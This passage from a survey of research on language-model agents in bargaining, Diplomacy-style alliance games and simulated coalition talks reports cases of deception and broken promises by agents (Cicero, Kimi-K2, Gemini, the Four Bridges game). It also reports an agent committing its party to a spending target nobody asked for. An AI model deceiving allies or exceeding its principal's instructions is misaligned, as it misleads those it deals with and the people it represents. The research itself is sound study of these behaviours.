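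Under unanimity, the students' proposals included everyone, and disagreement came mainly from voters who wanted a little more. In Ali's games, the voters accepted every deal that helped them, and the proposers made the mistakes. The rules partly explain this difference, because an agent that rejects a final offer gets only its fallback and can't gain by holding out. Ali's results therefore don't test for holding out, the main drawback that Buchanan and Tullock expected from unanimity. Agents might hold out if they had several rounds.

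In a later experiment, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules. But delay can be useful. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* describes a result by Eraslan and Merlo that a majority can settle too early when the sum might grow.

Human proposers also use their power less than the model predicts. Baranski and Morton pooled the data from majority-rule experiments and found that, in groups of three patient players, experienced proposers asked for an average share of 52%, compared with the predicted 67%. When players could talk first, the average rose to 61%. The share hardly depended on how much players lost by waiting, although the model predicts that it should. Proposers had some reason to ask for less, because people who disliked an offer retaliated against the proposer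 in later rounds.

People with mathematical training, at least, bargain harder when making a final offer. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) had students at the California Institute of Technology play majority-rule games with one, two or three rounds. In the one-round games, 86% of proposals sought the vote of a single partner, always the weaker one, with the proposer keeping 77% on average. In the three-round games, the proposer's average share of such deals was just over half, and most were nearly equal splits.

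An example adapted from theirs shows why longer games are harder. Alice, Bob and Carol divide 1 and propose in that order. If all three proposals fail, they get fallbacks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Carol looks strongest, since she has the best fallback and the last word. To solve the game, start from the end:

- In round three, Carol buys Alice's vote for 0.2 and keeps 0.8. Bob gets nothing.
- In round two, Bob can therefore buy Alice's vote for 0.2 as well. He keeps 0.8 and Carol gets nothing.
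- In round one, Carol expects nothing if Alice's proposal fails, so Alice can take the whole sum with Carol's vote.

Few people would predict this, and fewer would count on the others to predict it. Agranov and colleagues found that voters cared more about fairness in the longer games, which made equal offers safer.

Qwen failed in a game that needs none of this reasoning. But even people may not play a final-offer game well with training alone. In *Self-Interest, Inequality, and Entitlement in Majoritarian Decision-Making*, Diermeier and Gailmard (2006) had people make one final offer under majority rule with known fallbacks, a design close to Ali's. Their subjects treated a fallback as something its owner deserved, and proposers chose the coalition that required giving away the least only about 40% of the time, according to Baranski and Morton's summary. People in such games may pass up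 points because they care about fairness. Fairness cannot explain Qwen's self-defeating offers, because they were not generous to anyone.

### Letting others put proposals forward

If the problem is the agent that controls the ballot, one remedy is to give it less control. Tremewan and Vanberg (2018), in *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining*, let all three members of a group propose and accept divisions at any moment while the money shrank every ten seconds. Unanimity still took longer than majority rule, but under majority rule the person whose proposal won now tended to get less than their coalition partner. Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) found a similar trade-off when they let people amend a proposal before the vote, with benefits spread more evenly but agreement taking longer.

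In *NomicLaw* (2025), language models also play a game with open proposals. Every agent proposes a legal rule in each round and votes for one proposal, which may be its own, so no agent controls the ballot. A winning proposal earns 10 points, and a tied or undecided vote earns 5. But the agents don't represent anyone with interests of their own, so the game can't be used to test whether a winning rule leaves somebody worse off than having no rule.

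*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) comes closer to measuring harm. Its agents share a resource that they can exhaust, and they propose and vote on laws to manage it. Before each vote, a trial run shows what the law would do. In the basic version of two games, played by eight sets of models, the agents passed 36% of proposed limits on how much each could take. They passed 4 of the 248 proposed laws that would have removed agents named on the ballot.

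This looks very different from GPT-4.1's majority votes, where 15 of 24 offers passed at one group's expense. The whole explanation may be that removal from the game is a far heavier loss than a few points. Seeing the victims' names may also have deterred the voters, though the agents rejected 65 of 69 removal laws whose trial run had not yet removed anyone. Ali's voters were told to serve only their own groups and saw a comparison of their own payoffs. Adding the third group's loss to the ballot would show whether agents with those instructions consider it at all.

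## Forming and keeping alliances

Ali's agents never had to trust one another, because a single vote settled everything. In an alliance, one partner usually has to keep its promise first. In the council example, once B has voted for the clinic, A scores 3 if she keeps her promise to vote for the bridge and 5 if she breaks it.

A may still keep her promise if she expects to need B again. Suppose that after each trade they have another to make with probability q, and that B never deals again with a partner who cheats. Keeping every promise is then worth 3 + 3q + 3q² + … = 3/(1 − q) to A, and cheating at once is worth 5, so A does better by keeping her word if q is above 0.4. This requires no outside enforcement, but B has to notice the cheating, remember it and still be around to respond.

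### Cicero

The board game Diplomacy makes such promises hard to rely on. Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War, and whoever controls a majority of the regions called supply centres wins. Each turn, players talk in private and then all give orders to their armies and fleets at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, so most conversations are about help. England can promise to support a German move into Sweden and then attack Germany instead, with no penalty under the rules, and Germany finds out only when it is too late to change its own orders.

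In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, the first program to play the full game at a human level. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how they joined a small language model, trained on messages from about 40,000 human games, to a separate planning system. The planner predicted what every player would do by assuming that player i tries to maximise

uᵢ − λ × D(πᵢ, τᵢ).

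Here uᵢ is the expected value of the player's strategy πᵢ, τᵢ is what people usually do in that position after such a conversation, and D measures how far πᵢ differs from τᵢ. When λ is large, the planner predicts that players will act much as people usually do after such a conversation, and when it is small, that they will follow their interests whatever they said. Cicero therefore never had to label a message as a lie, because the formula already included any gain a player would make by breaking their word.

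The planner then chose a move for Cicero and a useful move for its partner, and the language model wrote a message to match. This kept Cicero largely honest about its plans when it wrote each message. But it planned again after every message, so it could abandon a sincere promise minutes later. Cicero also filtered out messages that would reveal too much to an opponent. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) notes that Park and colleagues (2024) found that Cicero deceived other players despite its honesty training.

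Cicero played 40 games in an online league whose members did not know that one player was a program. It averaged 25.8% of the available score, where an equal share for seven players would be 14.3%, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues concede that Cicero considered only how a conversation would affect the current turn. It never estimated how a betrayal would hurt it later, whereas A stays honest in the council because it makes that estimate.

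### Persuasion or better moves

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, asked whether Cicero won because of its messages or its moves. They first ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. Depending on the game, these three wrote freely, discussed only moves, or sent random messages from old games. Discussing only moves worked best, but it gained a copy just 0.2 supply centres over sending random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8. This is weak evidence about conversations with people, though, because copies that share a planner may have little to tell one another.

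The researchers then ran 24 games that mixed people with copies of Cicero. Cicero won 20, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 by chance. It also finished with more centres on average than people did in each of the seven roles.

To measure persuasion, the researchers had people enter their intended moves before the talks. An attempt counted as successful if the recipient then made a suggested move that they had not planned. People's attempts to persuade other people succeeded 21.1% of the time, and Cicero's succeeded 10.9% of the time. This supports the view that Cicero won mainly through its moves. Markus Zijlstra, who worked on Cicero, gives a different impression. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), he saw it learn to exploit features of the negotiation phase. This is one expert's observation, and it could be true even though Cicero persuaded people less often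 than they persuaded each other.

Distrust may explain part of the gap, because this time the players knew that a program was taking part. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. Yet software that compared messages with moves found broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of messages between people. (Only about half of the commitments it flagged were actually broken, so the comparison is rough.) People also lied more to Cicero, marking about 5.3% of their own messages to it as lies, compared with 2.0% of their messages to one another, by the paper's counts. An agent may therefore be trusted less as an ally even if it keeps its commitments as well as its rivals do.

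### What general-purpose models do

Cicero was built only to play Diplomacy, whereas Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had ordinary language models play the full game without special training. The tested model always played France, against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from Mistral. Players exchanged three rounds of messages before each set of moves, and games ended no later than the in-game year 1925.

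A model's score was the sum of the years it survived, the centres it held and a bonus for winning early, so a model that survived to the end without winning got 25 points plus its number of centres. Over 20 games each, OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2 points, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 averaged 40.6, and Google's Gemma 3 12B, the weakest of the twelve models, averaged 29.4. France is the easiest power to play and the opponents were weak, so these scores are better for ranking the models than for judging how well they play.

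For four models, the researchers also used GPT-4o to pick out promises and check them against the orders that followed. The table shows the share of promises each model broke in its eight games.

| Model | Not to attack, or to protect | To stay out of a conflict | To attack together | To support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
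| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

On average, Gemini broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. Duffy and colleagues think the models understood which promises would limit them most and broke those, but incompetence would produce much the same pattern. A model can keep a promise to stay out of a conflict by doing nothing, and many models left their units in place more than half the time. Supporting an ally takes a precise order, which the models seldom gave and often got wrong. According to the prompt, the models also would not see the full conversation when writing orders, so some promises may have dropped out of their summaries, though a principal loses its ally's support whether the ally forgot its promise or chose to break it.

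Two games show how much an agent's conduct can depend on its opponent. In one, Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Italy with war unless it withdrew its armies. Italy complied, but Kimi-K2 later invaded anyway. In the other, Kimi-K2 played Turkey against o3, which demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire. Kimi-K2 gave up the city although it could have defended it, and o3 later eliminated Turkey. This looks like capitulation, since Turkey got nothing of value for its concession.

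Changing the prompt greatly affected how the models played. Under the basic prompt, Mistral-Small left its units in place 58.9% of the time. When the researchers told it that this was a sure way to lose and compared its units to conquistadors, the figure fell to 24.1%. The same prompt raised Devstral-Small's wins as France from three games out of ten to nine. The researchers did not report whether the bolder models also broke more promises.

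### Deception as an instruction

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did measure this, in a simpler game based on Risk. Four players fight over twelve territories, and each has a secret goal of conquering two particular regions. They can make private, non-binding deals and send troops to help one another. Players see only the attacks they make or suffer, so the others learn of a betrayal only if someone tells them.

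Forty people played 82 games against three agents each, and the researchers reran the same starting positions with agents alone. People won 41.5% of their games, Gemini 3.1 Pro 44.6%, and a mixed pool of six models 22.0%. People kept 65.4% of their agreements, the pool 70.2%, and Gemini 77.7%. Only the gap between people and Gemini is statistically clear, although the paper's abstract describes people as significantly less reliable than agents. Gemini's private reasoning also showed an intent to mislead in 31.2% of negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the pool. Gemini could keep more agreements and still be more deceptive because a player can hide its goal from an ally without breaking any agreement.

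The researchers then changed one agent's instructions or options in 162 starting positions.

| Change to the agent | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| It cannot negotiate | 12.3% |
| It deals with only one opponent | 16.7% |
| It bargains harder | 30.9% |
| It seeks more military support | 30.9% |
| It deceives when necessary | 32.7% |

Telling agents to deceive raised the share of deceptive negotiations from 21.1% to 83.0%, while the share of agreements kept fell only from 70.6% to 62.2%. Agents told to deceive won just three more games than those told to bargain harder, so a principal who wants a tougher agent may get most of the benefit without asking it to lie. Lying should help less where opponents meet the same agent again and remember how it behaved than it did here, where each game started afresh.

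### Would anyone rather switch groups?

An alliance can also end because a member finds a better alliance. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested whether agents sort themselves into Nash-stable groups, meaning that no agent would gain by working alone or joining another group, whether or not that group would accept the agent.

The groups form to answer questions that require mathematics, facts and logic. A group's skill is the average of the highest member rating in each subject. Each member receives an equal share of that skill minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × k¹·³, where k is the number of members. The table applies the formula to three agents from the paper's example.

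| Group | Skill | Cost | Value | Each member's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Agent 2 alone | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Agent 3 alone | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The paper gives only the last two groups, to show that a larger group can be worth less. The first three rows show that the pair isn't stable either, because agent 1 would triple its share by leaving. The only stable arrangement is three agents each working alone.

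In the main experiment, six agents ran on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, all models from 2024. When the prompt took them through the costs and benefits of each group, 73.2% of 400 runs ended in an arrangement classed as stable, compared with 41.8% when it only asked for a preference. But the researchers checked stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move. By the published formula and the researchers' estimates of each agent's skills, every agent would be better off alone, getting at least 0.51, than in any larger group, where it would get no more than 0.20. The 73.2% therefore measures how often the agents wanted to stay put, and an agent that always misjudged its options in the same way would help to raise it. Such an agent could keep its principal in a bad coalition.

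### What carries over to a legislature

Like these players, legislators have to choose partners, and the agents that could not negotiate did badly in O'Neill and colleagues' game. An alternative partner also strengthens a party's bargaining position, since A can threaten to take her clinic to C if B asks too much. Repeated dealing seems to matter too, because an agent that dealt with a single opponent kept 77.0% of its agreements instead of 70.6%, although it won somewhat fewer games. The trust scores in Sarker and colleagues' five-party game were meant to carry this kind of experience from one negotiation to the next.

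An agent's credibility may depend on whether the others know that someone has private information. In the game Four Bridges, one of four agents learns which of four rooms is deadly, and the others don't know that anyone has been told. Casey and colleagues found that the informed agent deceived the others in 73% of runs, counting unhelpful silence as deception. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Opus 5 and two other models. When the researchers told everyone that one player knew, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. Rules that require legislators to disclose their interests might have a similar effect on their agents, though a 70-second survival game is only indirect evidence for that.

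Betrayal is more tempting in Diplomacy than in most legislatures. Only one player can win outright, and a player with no units left cannot retaliate and will never be needed as an ally again. A party that loses a vote normally keeps its seats and can retaliate the following week. Diplomacy players also move secretly and simultaneously, whereas legislators usually vote in the open. A legislator who wants a bridge can ask a partner to vote for it first, or put both members' projects in one bill so that neither has to trust the other.

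None of the players in these games had constituents. When Kimi-K2, playing France, invaded Italy, it had no voters who might have wanted peace or opposed allying with Italy at all. A legislator's agent could keep every promise to its allies and still fail the people it represents, if those people would have rejected the alliance.

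## Simulated coalition governments

In a parliamentary system, a government needs a majority in parliament to support it, or at least not to vote it down. If no party has a majority, a politician or party called the formateur leads talks with possible partners. The talks normally produce a written coalition agreement, which lists the policies the partners will carry out together, including their compromises, and may also divide the ministries among them.

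Each of those parties published a manifesto before the election, so researchers can give an agent its party's manifesto, let it negotiate with the other parties' agents, and compare the result with what the parties actually agreed. The manifesto serves the same purpose as the Stanford interviews and has the same weakness. It sets out a party's positions in detail but rarely indicates which ones the party would give up first.

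### Predicting which promises survive

Moghimifar, Li and colleagues (2024) present *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents* as the first attempt to model coalition negotiations with language models. Their dataset, POLCA, covers two-party coalitions from 2011 to 2013 in Austria, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, the Netherlands and Portugal, and contains about 18,760 statements from twelve manifestos. For each statement, GPT-4 read the most similar passages of the coalition agreement and judged whether the agreement included the statement fully, partly or not at all. GPT-4 labelled 13% of the statements as fully included and 45% as partly included, but no political scientist checked these labels.

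The agents had to reproduce the labels by negotiating, and they made decisions at two levels. At the upper level, an agent chose which manifesto statement to raise next. At the lower level, the two agents discussed that statement for up to three rounds. An agent could support it, oppose it, propose a new wording or "compromise". To compromise, an agent offered to support one of the other party's statements that it had previously opposed, in return for support on its own statement. This is logrolling, although the researchers do not report how often the agents did it.

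The agents also received written criticism of their earlier moves, which drew on how closely the results so far matched the real agreement. This makes the task easier than a true forecast, where nobody knows the agreement yet.

Moghimifar and colleagues scored the predictions with the F1 measure, which for each label is

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R),

where P is the share of the model's guesses of that label that are right and R is the share of true cases that it finds. They averaged the three labels' scores, so the rare label "fully included" counts as much as the others. With GPT-3.5 playing the parties, the average across the twelve manifestos was 46.5 out of 100. Random guessing would score about 31, which is also roughly what the smallest model, Llama 7B, achieved.

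Negotiation seems to have added almost nothing to the predictions. GPT-3.5 averaged 45.7 when it classified each statement without negotiating. Moghimifar and colleagues take the difference as evidence that a classifier misses how earlier steps in a negotiation affect later ones. But negotiation gave the better prediction for only seven of the twelve parties, and its scores ranged from 6.4 points above the classifier's to 6.9 points below. García and colleagues similarly found that one agent could do about as well as six in the sports-complex game.

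### Training an agent to take its party's side

The prompt alone assigned GPT-3.5 its party. *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) argues that a prompt is not enough to keep a model partisan. Developers train chatbots on human ratings, which reward helpful and balanced answers. A prompt can add a partisan role to that training, but according to the paper, the model returns to an encyclopedia's neutral tone when another agent challenges it.

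They therefore changed the model itself, starting from Google's Gemma-3 27B. Their simulation covers the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium. The Flemish nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld formed a government there.

Gemma first turned each passage of a party's manifesto into training examples. Each example had a question a citizen might ask, a preferred answer based on the passage, and a rejected answer that either argued from an opposing ideology or avoided taking a side. For example, N-VA's manifesto opposes forced school mergers, so a suitable question would be whether a small school will have to merge. The preferred answer would begin "We will not force…", and a rejected one might say there are good arguments on both sides.

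Training then had two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate the preferred answers, so that it spoke as the party ("we will") instead of describing it from outside ("the party proposes"). The second stage used a method called direct preference optimization, which increases

log[p(preferred) ÷ p₀(preferred)] − log[p(rejected) ÷ p₀(rejected)].

p is the probability that the model now gives a particular answer, and p₀ is that probability after the first stage. The model can increase this quantity by making the partisan answer more likely or the neutral one less likely. Imitation alone only makes the partisan answer more likely, so the researchers expected a model trained that way to still tend toward neutral answers.

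This training may make an agent more partisan than its party, because it discourages non-committal answers even when the party is undecided on a question or willing to compromise. The researchers also told the agents to state their "red lines" in the talks, but the agents had to infer these from manifestos that may not have contained any.

### Does prompting really fail?

Van Mulders and colleagues did not run the same negotiation with agents that had only a prompt, and they leave that comparison to future work. Their own evidence for training agents rather than only prompting them is a remark that an untrained formateur favoured moderate parties in initial tests. They otherwise rely on earlier studies, not all of which support the point. They cite *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) as showing that training shifts a model's ideology more coherently than prompting does, but its tests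 compare different kinds of training data, not training with prompting.

Better evidence comes from Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*. They prompted agents to be Republicans or Democrats and had them debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Many debates included a third agent, which was told only that it was an American. Between rounds, each agent rated from 0 to 10 how serious the problem was.

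The partisans' ratings moved towards those of the plain American, even in debates that it did not join. Two Republicans who talked only to each other became more moderate, whereas people in like-minded groups tend to become more extreme. The prompted partisans therefore drifted towards the model's own opinion rather than towards neutrality. On every topic except immigration, that opinion was close to the Democrats', and the Republicans moved further than the Democrats did. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports something similar in Gemma 7B, an older and smaller model from the same family as the one used for Flanders. Agents told to be neutral often took a side, sometimes more strongly than the partisans.

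Taubenfeld and colleagues also tested training as a remedy, using answers written by a Republican agent. After they trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to imitate these answers, the plain American's final rating for racism fell from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 1.9, depending on how many of the model's weights they trained. Adding a preference-training stage lowered it to 0.4. With that stage, the model's score on a standard test of general knowledge fell from 59.0% to 57.0%, compared with 48.6% after the heaviest imitation training.

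These results support the two-stage method used in *Digital Pantheon*, because the model's default opinion moved furthest when training included the preference stage. But a rating of 0.4 is almost at the end of the scale. If a party's voters averaged 4, an agent with that rating would misrepresent them about as badly as the original model did.

Other researchers have trained models on specific ideologies. *Llama meets EU* (2024) adapted a model to the speeches of five party groups in the European Parliament. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2025) trained small models on five American positions, from the progressive left to the conservative right, and found that explicit prompts added little to the effect of training. Neither study involved bargaining, and the models in all of these tests date from 2024 or earlier. It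 would be simple to run the missing comparison by giving an untrained Gemma the same manifesto passages and seeing whether it concedes more.

### From manifesto to agreement

The Flemish agents negotiated over 22 policy topics. On each, the three parties stated their positions, and the formateur wrote a draft and revised it over four rounds. Before each turn, the software searched the agent's manifesto for up to five relevant passages and put them in its prompt as limits on what it could concede. Van Mulders and colleagues write that this prevented agents from giving up core promises, but an instruction in a prompt is weaker than a rule in code, such as the one that held the Stanford agents to their deals. The procedure they describe has no final vote. The formateur judged whether the parties had reached a balanced consensus, so a party could not reject the draft and take its fallback.

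The researchers then traced every clause of the final agreement back to its origin. Another model, Qwen3.6 27B, sorted the clauses into five types, using the parties' opening statements and the manifesto passages that the search had found. A party earned points for clauses that came from its manifesto. If a clause merged several parties' proposals, each of those parties got a point. The table combines three runs of the simulation and also shows how often Qwen found each type of clause in the real 2019 agreement.

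| Where the clause came from | Points | Share of clauses | Fully in the real agreement | Partly | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto, preserved | 3 | 43.7% | 13.9% | 38.9% | 47.2% |
| Manifesto, diluted | 2 | 13.7% | 4.5% | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| Several manifesto passages, merged | 1 | 13.7% | 14.2% | 44.7% | 41.1% |
| Opening statement only | 0 | 6.8% | 5.6% | 35.2% | 59.2% |
| Neither (invented in the talks) | 0 | 22.1% | 4.0% | 20.7% | 75.4% |

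These shares are based on 2,629 classifications, but the number of separate clauses is probably about 1,315. Qwen graded each run twice, and the parties' point totals only fit if the 2,629 include both gradings. The published margins of error are too narrow because they treat all the classifications as independent. No human checked a sample of Qwen's labels.

Qwen could find no source for more than a fifth of the agreement, including a clause that set a target of 1.15% of gross national product for education. This should worry a principal, because an agent that commits its party to a spending target nobody asked for has exceeded its instructions, even if the target sounds attractive.

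The true share of invented clauses may be smaller, though. Qwen compared each clause only with the passages the search had found, but the agents had trained on nearly the whole manifesto. An agent could therefore have repeated a real promise that the search missed, and Qwen would have recorded it as having no source. Searching the full manifestos for these clauses would show how often that happened.

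### A winner by design?

N-VA earned the most points in every run, followed by CD&V and Open Vld.

| Party | Seats | Share of the coalition's seats | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average share of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-VA | 35 | 50.0% | 43.7% | 37.2% | 39.1% | 40.0% |
| CD&V | 19 | 27.1% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 33.0% | 31.8% |
| Open Vld | 16 | 22.9% | 26.6% | 30.2% | 27.8% | 28.2% |

Van Mulders and colleagues treat this stable ranking as a finding about the negotiation, but the design favoured N-VA in two ways. The formateur ran on N-VA's trained model, though it was prompted to act as a neutral broker. It also received each party's Banzhaf index, which measures voting power by how often a party's votes are pivotal across all possible coalitions. The researchers chose a partisan formateur over an untrained one because only the partisan one accounted for these differences in power.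 All three runs used the same design, so they show that the result is stable but do not show what caused N-VA's lead.

A real formateur's party also has a proposer's advantage, but it still has to win its partners' votes. In Flanders, N-VA needed both partners because a majority in the 124-seat parliament takes 63 votes and no two of the three parties had that many. If only these three parties counted, each would have a Banzhaf index of one third, because any one of them could prevent a majority by withdrawing. N-VA's index would be higher if the calculation included possible majorities with opposition parties. The researchers do not report the values they gave the formateur.

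Running the formateur on CD&V's model, with the same indices, would separate the two influences. If CD&V then came first, N-VA's earlier lead would have come from the model used for the formateur. If N-VA still led, the indices or the content of its manifesto would be a likelier explanation.

The points are also a poor measure of how well each party did. A clause on animal welfare counts as much as one on education, as the researchers acknowledge. A party with a long, detailed manifesto has more proposals that can earn points. Because the tracing starts from the final text, it also misses every promise that a party dropped. CD&V could win dozens of minor clauses, lose the one policy it would have left the talks over, and still score well. To judge whether CD&V should have signed, an evaluator would need to know its priorities and the least it would accept.

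### Matching the real agreement

Taking all the clauses together, 9.9% appeared fully in the real agreement, 35.9% partly and 54.2% not at all. The researchers summarise this as

G = (full matches + 0.5 × partial matches) ÷ all clauses,

which comes to 0.278. The topics differed widely. In the per-topic figures that Van Mulders and colleagues give, education reached 0.491 and finance and budget only 0.147, with a full match for 1.1% of its clauses. Many of the absent clauses contained invented budgets, percentages or deadlines. A few contradicted the real agreement, which is a worse error, although the scoring counts it the same. The simulated parties wanted to strengthen Unia, a body that the real coalition decided to wind down, and they made a means test for social housing voluntary where the real agreement made it compulsory.

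Van Mulders and colleagues call the overall match notable because 45.8% of clauses had at least a partial counterpart, but that figure needs a baseline. In the POLCA data, 59% of the governing parties' manifesto statements appeared at least partly in their coalition agreements. Copying sentences at random from those manifestos would therefore have produced a higher match rate than the Flemish simulation did. The comparison is rough because the countries and grading models differ, and the POLCA rate ranges from 21% for one Portuguese party to 78% for the Irish Labour Party. Grading the raw Flemish manifesto passages against the 2019 agreement with Qwen would give a proper baseline and take little work. The simulated negotiation would have to beat that score to show any predictive value.

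The same problem affects the claim that a clause's source predicts whether it appears in the real agreement. Clauses from the manifestos matched the real agreement more often than invented ones, but real negotiators also worked from those manifestos, so this would be true even if the formateur had picked promises at random. Diluted clauses, which look most like the result of bargaining, did not do especially well. The paper's text gives all three manifesto-based types a G of 0.32 to 0.37, but its table gives diluted clauses 0.256, close to the 0.232 for clauses found only in an opening statement.

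The base model may also have learned the real agreement in training, since the text had been public for more than five years when Google released Gemma 3 in 2025. The researchers did not check whether the model could recall the agreement, and they took their list of 22 topics from it. The low rate of full matches and the direct contradictions suggest that Gemma was not reproducing the text, though it may have recalled the general direction on some topics. To test this, the researchers could ask the base model to write the agreement without manifestos or negotiation. They could also simulate a coalition that formed after the model's training data ends.

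### Merging texts is not logrolling

Van Mulders and colleagues label the merged clauses "logrolling", defining them as clauses that combine competing manifesto passages into something new. But logrolling is a trade across issues. CD&V might accept N-VA's policy on integration in return for its own policy on poverty, and both policies could enter the agreement unchanged. A clause that blends what each party wanted on integration is a compromise on one issue, and neither party need have gained anything elsewhere. Writing such a clause is closer to mediation, as in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025), where a mediator writes compromise texts.

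The point totals fit this reading. If only merged clauses earned points for more than one party, the average merged clause listed about 2.8 of the three parties as contributors. Most merged clauses apparently included something from all three parties, rather than an exchange between two.

The simulation probably did not let agents trade concessions across topics. Van Mulders and colleagues applied their procedure to each of the 22 topics and mention no step at which an agent could link one topic to another. If each topic had its own negotiation, CD&V could not offer a concession on integration in return for one on poverty. The older POLCA agents ran on a much weaker model, but their "compromise" move let them make such an offer.

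Even if the Flemish agents had traded across topics, the tracing would not have detected it. Qwen would have recorded N-VA's integration policy and CD&V's poverty policy as two preserved clauses, worth 3 points each, without connecting them. A trade would show up in what each party stopped asking for. To find one, an evaluator would also have to trace the manifestos forwards to the agreement, list the promises that disappeared, and check in the transcripts whether the party got anything in return.

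## Drafting a text that a majority will accept

The Flemish formateur mostly merged the parties' proposals into one text, as a mediator or a parliamentary clerk would. Unlike a negotiator, who tries to get the best terms for one side, a mediator has no side and tries to write a text that enough of the parties will accept.

A mediator still has power over the outcome, much as an agenda setter does. In the council of A, B and C, a clerk told to find a majority could combine any two of the three projects in a bill and leave the third legislator worse off. The bill with all three projects would leave everyone better off, but the instruction gives the clerk no reason to prefer it.

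### Resolutions for an invented parliament

*PoliCon* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models draft texts that a majority will accept, using 2,225 records of the European Parliament from 2009 to 2022. Each task used the two, four or six parties whose real votes on an issue differed most and gave them random shares of the seats. A model read background and each party's stance, then wrote a one-paragraph resolution.

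GPT-4o-mini acted as the judge. For each party, it scored from 0 to 9 how fully the draft met the party's demands and how feasible the draft was. The researchers averaged the two scores and treated the result as the share of the party's members who would vote yes, so a 6 stands for about 60%. The whole parliament's support is

u = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where uᵢ is a party's score and wᵢ its share of the seats. A simple majority requires u to be at least 5, and a two-thirds majority at least 6.67. In some tasks one party had a veto, so the draft needed a simple majority and a score of at least 6 from that party. Other tasks had no vote, and the model had to raise either the total score or the score of the least satisfied party.

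In an example about falling milk prices, the Greens hold 50% of the seats, the centre-right EPP and the left-wing GUE/NGL 20% each, and the Eurosceptic EFD 10%. The judge puts their support for a draft at 50%, 90%, 70% and 30% respectively. Weighted by seats, total support is 25 + 18 + 14 + 3 = 60%, enough for a simple majority but not for a two-thirds majority.

The table shows the results with four parties. The first two rows are for simple rules that use one party's stance as the resolution.

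| Drafter | Simple majority | Two-thirds | Majority with a veto | Score of the least satisfied party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a random party | 53% | 20% | 35% | 2.01 |
| Copy the largest party | 74% | 37% | 44% | 2.02 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80% | 39% | 55% | 3.50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78% | 45% | 55% | 3.42 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82% | 47% | 57% | 3.46 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 57% | 62% | 3.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89% | 57% | 64% | 3.78 |
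| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 57% | 66% | 3.91 |

Copying the largest party achieves a pass rate of 74%, which makes a rate near 90% less impressive than it sounds. With only two parties, copying won a simple majority 80% of the time and beat three of the six models. Drafting skill shows more clearly when a two-thirds majority is required, where the best models' drafts passed 57% of the time, compared with 37% for copying.

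The steep fall between the two majorities partly reflects where the thresholds are set. When GPT-4o tried to raise the total support of four parties, their average score was 6.62, which is well above the threshold of 5 but just below the threshold of 6.67.

The last column is the most discouraging, because the model's only task there was to help the least satisfied party, and no model got that party's average score above 4. By the judge's estimate, most of that party's members would typically still vote no.

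### Why the largest party gets its way

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on the largest party and cannot unite smaller ones. They compared the largest party's contribution to the vote with that of the other parties. The ratio averaged 0.91 to 0.95 in drafts that passed, depending on the model, and 0.58 to 0.67 in drafts that failed.

Some of this gap would appear no matter how fairly a model wrote. Given the seat shares in the milk example, if only 20% of the Greens vote yes, the other parties must average 80% support to reach a simple majority. If 70% of the Greens vote yes, the others need only 30%. Drafts that the largest party likes will therefore pass more often. The prompt also told the models to reflect each party's stance in proportion to its seats, so they favoured the largest party partly because they were following instructions. A fairer test would drop that line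 and use issues on which the smaller parties hold a majority and want compatible things.

The researchers also report a partisan bias. Although they assigned seats at random, the drafts pleased some parties more than others, in a pattern that resembled the real votes. They attribute this to the models' knowledge of real politics, but the stances could produce the same pattern. In their stances, parties that voted for the real resolution usually support the idea with a few suggestions, while parties that voted against it usually reject the idea, so any drafter would find the supporters easier to please.

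### A compromise as a point between two texts

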